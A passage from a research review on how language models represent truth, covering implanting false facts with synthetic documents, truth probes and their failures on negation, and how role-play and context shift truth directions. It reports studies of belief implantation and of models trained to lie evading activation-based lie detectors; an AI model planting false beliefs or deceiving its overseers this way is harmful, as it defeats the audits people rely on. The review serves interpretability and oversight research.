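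Holists would predict roughly this, since an egregious claim conflicts with more of what the model knows. A few paragraphs can explain a changed election result fairly completely. A description of inverse-cube gravity would have to account for planetary orbits, satellites and centuries of physics, and the model has read far more about those than 40,000 documents could replace.

In open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, belief in the false claims stayed level or rose with size. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers trained on synthetic conversations, took on the claims especially readily. It was the most capable model they tried, but it dates from 2025 and is far behind today's best.

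### What probes detect

A model might behave as if a claim were true while its activations still represented the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues first checked for this with ordinary truth probes trained on statements unrelated to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes classified the implanted version as true and the original version as false. This tended to fail only for the most egregious claims. But prompted models also passed this test, even though they gave up their claims under pressure, so passing is only weak evidence of deep belief.

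They then ran a much harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones by the same method, and added 20 topics they hadn't implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe to separate true from false statements on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. They call this *adversarial probing*, because the probe can learn what distinguishes implanted falsehoods in particular. The implanted true facts prevent the probe from succeeding just by recognising topics the model learned from synthetic documents.

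These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed every false event set after the training cutoff and three of the five set before it. The later events are easier to implant because the model's original training contained nothing to contradict them. Implanting the three earlier events is more impressive, since the model had probably read about what really happened. Probes trained without the implanted true facts detected more of the earlier events, but still largely classified two of the five as true.

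A probe can detect an implanted claim even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. To see what the probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues broke its direction down into more interpretable features. Some were unsurprising, such as those for conspiracy theories and false statements about geography. Another was for hypothetical scenarios, such as what would happen if someone tried to hit a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. This feature counted as a sign of falsehood, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims as true in an imagined world.

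Other features seem to reflect the style of the documents. The probe treated features for normal or conventional things as signs of truth, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages. When asked whether it held any surprising beliefs, a model often mentioned the implanted claim. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognise claims that the training text presented as unexpected. The implanted true facts don't fully rule this out, since they may have been less surprising to the model that wrote about them.

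Disbelief is the more natural explanation for inverse-cube gravity, because the model also calls the law false when it checks a text. The probes detected the subtle claims too, but models generally defended those claims under pressure, so traces of the training text are at least as likely an explanation as disbelief. Researchers could test this by implanting true facts through documents that call them astonishing, then checking whether the probe still separates true from false.

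The training may also affect how a model represents unrelated statements. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, scored statements such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games" on a scale where true statements normally score near 1 and false ones near 0. In a model with eight billion weights, the average gap between true and false statements was 0.88 before training. It fell to 0.78 after training on the false claim about the temperature for baking cakes, and to 0.67 after training on the claim that the results of mathematics depend on location. Most of the change came from true statements scoring lower. The gap was still wide, but the drop is a concern for anyone who wants to change only one fact.

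### Does the fact need the narrative, or only the variety?

The most successful edits train the model on documents that supply reasons, consequences and details along with the false fact. Their success seems to favour the view that a fact can change only together with its narrative, but the variety of the documents may also explain it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that variety alone can turn a fact the model can only recite into one it can use.

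The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in which Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how varied they were. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the full description, so the training data repeated all the reasons and consequences thousands of times. This worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim to something else. For the model to apply the claim well, the documents therefore had to present it in many different settings as well as supply the whole narrative.

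AlphaEdit's results are consistent with this, since it was given the description in pieces and still failed. Adding more rewordings of each piece didn't reliably help. But AlphaEdit is poorly suited to long claims. A sentence about the margin of a vote needs enough context to identify the vote, and the extra words interfere with the subject representation that the method edits. This may be why it failed, rather than anything about how models connect facts.

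Varying the wording of a fact without giving it a narrative has limits too. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models (3 to 14 billion weights) on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each fact. They then continued training on the same sentences with a new answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but often confirmed both answers when asked whether each was correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It is unsurprising, since the new sentences didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong.

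In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, ordinary probes usually classified the original fact as false after document training. A fuller account can explain why the old answer is wrong, or at least be incompatible with it. The two experiments differ in their models, facts and measures, so comparing them gives only tentative evidence that variety makes a new fact usable and a consistent account helps it replace the old one.

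A fact and its narrative could still be separable inside the network. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims using rank-one updates, which are very small changes to the weights, although this took ten passes through the documents instead of one. The large amount of text seems to be needed to find the right change, even if that change is small.

It is also unclear how much the models infer for themselves. Some of the 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F may well discuss oven wear or safety in commercial kitchens, so the model could be repeating a consequence stated in them. The models certainly generalise to some extent, since those trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. But *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found that the effects of finetuning on liberal and conservative conversations can weaken with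 distance from the training text. Researchers could test how far a model extends an implanted fact by itself by removing every document that mentions bakery equipment before training, then asking the model for the maintenance budget.

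## The view that models carry a signal for truth apart from what they say

A model can state a falsehood that it has the information to recognise as false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that training on human text rewards a model for repeating common misconceptions, and training on human ratings rewards answers that merely look right. But telling true from false is useful for many tasks, so training may also produce an internal representation of truth. The model's activations might then represent a statement as false even as the model asserts it.

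On this view, the same signal tracks truth in statements about cities, arithmetic and medicine, and an auditor can read it without relying on the model's answers. Someone who had edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could check whether the model represents the new location as true or has only learned to say "Rome".

### Finding truth without labels

Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a probe without labels showing which statements are true. It relies on the constraint that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

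1. The researchers take questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−).
2. They run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which word came last.
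4. They train a probe p, which turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term favours probes that push one of the two probabilities towards zero.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
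|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS probes also transferred between tasks, with those trained only on questions about whether Amazon reviews were positive averaging 71.8% across the other tasks.

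The result that best fits the idea of hidden knowledge comes from UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers before the real one, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS, which reads answers from the model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the model started to imitate the errors while its activations still marked the right answers. But according to a footnote, questions with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model instead. Most of the other models weren't misled. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

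### Adding a truth vector

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also tested whether a *truth direction* affects what a model does. A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. They used Llama 2 models and simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Activation patching showed that information about the whole statement collects at its last word and full stop, so they took activations from there.

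Their *difference-of-means* probe is very simple:

truth direction = average activation on true statements − average activation on false statements

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the boundary that best separates true statements from false ones. If another feature overlaps with truth, the boundary may tilt to reduce that feature's influence, giving a direction that classifies well but isn't the one the model uses. The difference of means doesn't have this problem.

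In the causal test, a prompt gave two labelled examples, then a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and asked the model to label it TRUE or FALSE. The researchers added the truth direction to the activations on false statements, or subtracted it on true ones. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

(D after adding the direction − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

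Suppose D is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and adding the direction raises D for false statements to 0.48. The effect is then 1.28/1.6, or 0.8. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, on cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
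| Logistic regression, on cities | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS, on cities | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means, on likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first three directions came from statements about cities and their negations, yet they changed the models' verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers also classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy in both models. The statements about cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary have no obvious feature in common other than being true or false.

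The truth signal isn't just a measure of how plausible the text is, though true statements may also be more probable. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance at telling true from false in some sets of statements, especially negations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that ending makes the statement false.

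But in the last row of the table, a direction for likely text changed many verdicts even though it classifies truth poorly. This is a problem for the causal test, because a direction can evidently push a model towards "TRUE" without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the direction had this effect partly because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable, and they list it among the things they couldn't explain.

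### When the probe and the answer disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied cases in which a probe and a model's answer disagree. When they asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, but a probe on its activations favoured "no". The model could be said to "know" the answer and state the opposite. Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and found that it was uncommon. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

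| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True or false claims written by volunteers and paid workers | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Often the model was confidently wrong while the probe's estimate was close to 50%, so the probe's main advantage was that its confidence better matched its accuracy. In other cases, the model was confidently right and the probe was unsure, which is why combining the two helped on the science questions. The probe therefore did not capture everything the model knew.

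Confident, direct contradictions were common only for the third set of questions, where the probe also made many errors. The model's answers there were barely better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results. The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from labelled examples while the model just answers. When the researchers finetuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers were better than the probe's on two of the three sets.

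There is other evidence that models contain answers they don't give. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out* (2025), argue that models have such hidden factual knowledge. Davidson and colleagues found a related gap in behaviour alone. Models learning invented facts could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the earlier answers collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more gradually. Confirming an answer is easier than producing one, so a probe that judges proposed answers can outperform the model's own answers even if the model isn't concealing anything.

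### The problem with "not"

A probe that detects truth should also work on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. In a model with 33 billion parameters, the probe correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about science, a subject left out of its training. On negated versions of such statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53% to 60%.

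CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on pairs of a statement and its negation. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, even though its loss was close to zero. At the model's last layer, the probe gave statements without "not" an average score of 0.968 and those with "not" an average of 0.035. The probe had learned to detect negation, which was enough to nearly minimize the loss.

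Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this, and it does stop a linear probe from separating the two kinds of sentence completely, because both then have the same average activation. The scores Levinstein and Herrmann report come from a small non-linear network, which can use other differences between the groups, though they say the other designs they tried had similar outcomes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the underlying assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after the subtraction, but this isn't guaranteed.

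Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no consistency test can single out truth. The probability that a statement is true and the probability that it isn't add up to 1, but so do the probability that it is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed". A probe for "true and commonly believed" could therefore satisfy the CCS loss just as well.

Probes trained with labels have a similar problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of. Among those statements, the true ones may also be the ones that are easy to check or appear in textbooks. Marks and Tegmark accept that their experiments can't distinguish truth from such properties.

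This argument doesn't show that probes detect one of the alternatives instead of truth, and each test on a new subject and each causal test rules some alternatives out. But those that remain differ from truth mainly on statements that people get wrong or can't check, which are the ones an auditor would most like to test.

An accurate probe may not reveal what the model represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare using such a probe to consulting an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. Someone can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he doesn't act on them. A probe's output would count as the model's belief only if the model used the same information in the same way.

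### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain the failure on negations by proposing that true and false statements separate in a plane instead of along a single line. One direction in the plane, g, reflects truth in general. The other, h, also separates true from false, but in opposite ways for affirmed and negated statements. In a simplified version, after subtracting the average over all statements,

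activation = t(g + s·h)

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose g and h are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. On affirmed statements alone, the difference of means points along g + h. The probe's score for any statement is then

(g + h) · t(g + s·h) = t(1 + 4s)

This is 5t for affirmed statements but −3t for negated ones, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong:

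| Statement | Activation | Score along g + h | Score along g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | g + h | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | −g − h | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | g − h | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −g + h | 3 | −1 |

In this example, the activation includes +h whenever the sentence mentions Paris and France, and −h whenever it mentions Paris and Italy, whether or not it contains "not". So h may represent only that the two places go together. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that some of their probes might be detecting this kind of close association. Training on equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements cancels h out of the averages and leaves g.

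Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in models from the Llama and Gemma families. Their classifier was right 93.8% of the time when tested on lies that a model itself produced in 52 realistic scenarios. In an earlier version of the results, it scored 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the direction g was a basic feature of the model or a mixture of other features, in which case it might fail on French text, for example. Bürger replied that the experiments couldn't rule out a mixture, but that g had still worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and the realistic lies.

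### Different layers, different directions

The lengths of g and h can differ between layers of a network. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

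From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified similar statements almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. Later, in the middle layers, it classified both kinds well. At layer 7, h explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g about 10%, a ratio close to the one in the example above. By layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that g explained more than h.

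The simplified version predicts this sequence. If g has length 1, a true negated statement scores −3 when h has length 2, 0 when h has length 1, and 0.75 when h has length 0.5. It also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in the 13B model, where the directions for affirmed and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues examined. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane is a stage in the computation, not a general property of how models represent truth. This supports the idea of a truth signal, because the model seems to separate truth from association as it processes the sentence.

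Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the failures of truth probes more on the models than on the probes. They trained probes on affirmed statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5, the level of chance, as success. By this very low standard, the probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version.

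Bao and colleagues also probed one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was around layer 12, where g and h are about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version, so one would expect a mixed result there. The probes might have done better at a later layer. But the 70B models were probed at a similar relative depth, layer 33 of 80, so layer choice doesn't obviously explain why the larger models did better. To check that the probes weren't creating the signal themselves, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, and AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

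### Asking the model to judge

The prompt also affects the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, and at some layers the old probes did much worse on the new prompts. A control experiment showed that the change in the last token wasn't responsible. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, so what matters seems to be whether the model is asked to judge the statement at all.

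Asking the model for a judgment sometimes made the signal more general. Probes trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to facts about cities without this instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on those facts with it. Burns and colleagues had warned that CCS needs a model that actively evaluates the truth of its input, which a model that is only predicting text may not always do.

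The signal also weakened when judging a statement took several steps. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but one trained on statements with only two cities scored 0.57. The activations therefore contained some information about whether the longer statements were true, but not along the same direction. For arithmetic with three operations, true and false statements were thoroughly mixed. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions correctly, so the models may not have worked out the answers.

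The models tested so far have a family of truth directions rather than a single one, and these directions are most consistent with one another on simple facts. The experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and more capable models may represent the results of longer calculations better.

### Detecting lies

The signal is most valuable to an auditor when a model has a reason to mislead. *Did you lie?*, a LessWrong post, tests lie detectors in this setting. It describes 13 reasoning models trained to lie, whose chains of thought gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the lying was prompted, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training.

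This limits what we can conclude from Bürger and colleagues' good results, because the lies they studied came from a model responding to the context in its prompt. Training a model to lie changes its weights, so it may also change the representation that the detector depends on. The post concludes that we can't use current detectors to say confidently when a model is lying, though they may still be useful alongside other methods.

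### Why training might produce a truth signal

Nobody labels the statements in a model's training text as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a truth direction should exist. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that one arises because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

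The evidence from real text is thin. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, 2.09% of the events were marked as certainly false. The chance that two events from the same article both had this label was 0.09%, about twice what it would be if the labels were independent. But the label describes whether an event happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would presumably be marked false too. The figures may show only that reports of events not happening tend to appear in the same articles.

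The experiments are more convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two invented facts, each with a subject and an attribute. Both attributes were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both were random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading saves the model this much, on average, in predicting the second attribute:

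−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

Knowing whether a sequence is true provides 1 bit of information when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the model learned to separate true sequences from false ones. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, and the separation appeared suddenly after about 7,500 batches.

A simplified version of the model shows how this can work. Its attention layer adds the attribute the model has learned for the subject and subtracts the one in the text. If the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. The next step rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies whatever else the vector contains, including the prediction for the second fact. The model therefore makes a more confident prediction after a true statement. Without the rescaling, no linear probe on the simplified model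 could separate true statements from false ones.

Larger models show some of the same behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a factual prompt was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction at layer 11 tended to make it more likely again. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth signal can arise, probably not the only one.

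### Truth, or the kind of text?

In these experiments, a "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject in the training text. If most of that text repeated a misconception, this mechanism would mark the misconception as true. That would explain why ordinary truth probes usually classify a false claim as true after a model has trained on thousands of documents asserting it.

The signal reflects content as well as style, however. The invented sequences all look alike, so the model can only tell them apart by comparing the text with facts it has memorised. Critics who suspect that probes pick up surface cues would not predict this.

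But the model learns to make this check because it helps predict what comes next. For that, it needs to estimate how reliable the text as a whole is, and the truth of one statement is only evidence about that. A conspiracy theorist's pamphlet may contain a true sentence, for example, but the reader should still expect the next one to be false.

Most experiments with truth probes can't distinguish these possibilities, because each statement is all or nearly all of the text. In the invented sequences, the two facts are always both correct or both random. A better test would put true statements among false ones, and vice versa, to see whether the probe's output depends on the statement or on its neighbours. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that probes often respond even to context that shouldn't affect whether a statement is true, and *Exploring the generalization of LLM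 truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that truth directions can transfer poorly between conversation formats. The signal in real models probably reflects both the statement and the text around it.

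## The view that what a model represents as true depends on the role it is playing

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a model has no view of the facts separate from what it is saying. Anyone who looks for a truth signal assumes that it does. A model trained only to predict text continues any document in a plausible way. Developers can turn it into a chatbot by starting the document with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, so that the most plausible continuation is whatever that assistant would say. The assistant is a character, and the model need not believe what the character says. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" because a knowledgeable assistant would.

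On this account, users who get a chatbot to make threats have only prompted a different character, though they may feel that they have reached the real model underneath. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's behavior as "role-play all the way down".

Many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each reply narrows them down, so the model doesn't start with one fixed character. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a chatbot playing twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. The chatbot doesn't pick one and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well.

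On this view, we can still distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it names France as the champions. It is playing someone who tries to tell the truth from the standpoint of 2018, and it will probably give the same answer every time. A model that is making things up will give different answers if a user samples its answer repeatedly. A model playing a dishonest car dealer might be consistent with each customer, but it would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A user who plays both buyers can catch the lie by comparing the answers, without looking inside the model.

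Shanahan and colleagues are discussing how to describe behaviour, and take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. They also concentrate on models that have only learned to predict text, and say that further training may blur the distinction between the model and its character. The claim that a model's internal representation of truth depends on its role is stronger. An actor playing a medieval astronomer still knows that the Earth goes round the Sun. If a model is like the actor, a good truth probe should give the same reading whatever role the model plays, but if the model has no beliefs apart from its character's, the reading may change with the role.

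### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues, including Shanahan, ran the main test of the stronger claim in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a linear probe on the activations at that last word to tell right answers from wrong ones.

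A simple prompt made this first probe score wrong answers above right ones. The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse all its answers. They added two examples, including one in which the model said that the Earth was larger than the Sun. The probe may never have detected truth. Chatbots are usually supposed to answer truthfully, so the true answer is nearly always the expected one, and the probe could have learned to recognise expected answers instead.

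Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, with every answer labelled by whether it was really true. This probe had to find a direction that marks truth even when the model should say the reverse. They summarised its performance with a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score for the true answer − score for the false answer)

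Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −3 for the question about sound in space. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2 instead. A negative total means that the probe tends to rank falsehoods above truths.

### Chakras and consciousness

The researchers then gave the model two long conversations as if it had taken part in them, although other models had supplied its lines. In one, which came from earlier research, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. These are the shares of questions that Gemma answered correctly in each setting:

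| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The second probe's readings changed in the same way. Its margin for general facts stayed about the same in both conversations, but its margins for questions about consciousness and chakras became negative. Training the probe to work during opposite day did not make it work when the model talked like a guru. The reversal appeared in nearly all the layers where the probe worked at all, and it also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying a script.

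The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, where the "correct" answer is that the model has no experiences. Not everyone would accept that as a settled fact.

Contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth without labels, did worse. Lampinen and colleagues kept the 70 of 100 runs that sorted general facts with at least 90% accuracy in an empty context. After a conversation, many of these runs sorted even the general facts worse than chance.

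### Is it the role or the text?

A conversation full of claims about chakras might affect a model because the model is playing a role, or for other reasons. Lampinen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's reading switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. This is the best evidence for the role-play account, because both sides' claims were in the text throughout, and a model that just absorbed what it read should have drifted one way or settled in between.

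Lampinen and colleagues also had the model appear to write science fiction at a user's request, then asked it questions. The probe's readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model, also called Gemma, that became conscious, but still much less than after the conversations. The researchers suggest that a model adapts more when the text implies that it has played a part than when the pretence is explicit.

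The stories also differ from the conversations in other ways, such as topic and number of turns. Because the questions came after each story had ended, the experiment tests whether fiction carries over into later answers. It doesn't show how the model represents the Sun's inhabitants while writing about them.

A change of role can also undo part of the effect. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the truth but didn't fully recover. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts got worse, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. So the probe's reading can disagree with the model's answers, even on simple science.

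The shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-weight version. Small models are worse at following long conversations, so size may matter only because a model has to understand a role before it can adopt one. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with, so the researchers couldn't use it for the rest.

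The steering results are the most troubling for anyone who wants to control a model. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering the activations just before the answer in a particular direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely. It still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

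Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions, and that they haven't established how the changes come about. They read the activations after the answer was in the text, so they can't easily show that what the probe detects causes anything. Asking the question may itself change the role the model is playing, given that Poulis and colleagues found different truth directions when they asked a model to judge a statement.

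### Premises and passages

Context can change a truth probe's output even when the model is not playing a role. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tests this with pairs of statements in which a premise bears on a hypothesis. One question is whether New York's shortest days come in December or June. The premises say that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there, so they support "December" and contradict "June".

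In Llama 2 7B, a probe trained without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 alone, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. Relevant premises should affect the probe's output because they are evidence, but unrelated premises and premises made of random characters moved it about as much. Probes trained with premises did better, though irrelevant text still moved them about half as much as relevant text did.

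The experiments also included premises labelled "incorrect". A model could follow the label, or ignore it and rely on its own factual knowledge. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the model more likely to follow the label. A chatbot may therefore tend to represent as true whatever is asserted in the conversation. That could explain much of the chakras result without reference to roles, but it can't easily explain the switching in the two-sided argument.

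Some causal evidence also suggests that a model uses these judgments when it assesses later statements. When the researchers pushed a premise's activations towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, the probability of the hypotheses the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far a passage of text turns the truth direction. They prompted four models of 3 to 12 billion weights to support a statement and then to refute it, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activations behind the false response from those behind the true one. If v is this difference without the passage and w is the difference with it, the angle θ between them is given by

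cos θ = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

An angle of 0° would mean that the passage did not change the direction, and 90° would mean that the two directions had nothing in common. The angle was close to 90° in early layers, fell sharply in the middle layers, and then levelled off or rose again, never reaching zero. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradicting passages turned the direction 13° to 22° further than random or unrelated text did.

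These angles may not measure truth, though. For a true statement, v and w both run from the refuting response to the supporting one, and for a false statement both run the other way. Reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the results would be exactly the same if every true statement were relabelled as false. Adarsh and colleagues measured how context changes the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it, and they report that steering along these directions flips the models' responses. These results don't show that the passage changed what a model represents as true.

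### Fiction and assertion

A truth signal independent of the frame would have to separate what is true in a story from what is true in the world.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that one direction can cover both real-world truth and truth within fiction. They wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical conduct. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. A probe trained on facts like the boiling point of water can therefore classify the statement about Frodo as true. Presumably it detects whether a statement is correct by the relevant standard, which for Frodo is Tolkien's book, so an auditor couldn't use it to establish that Mordor doesn't exist.

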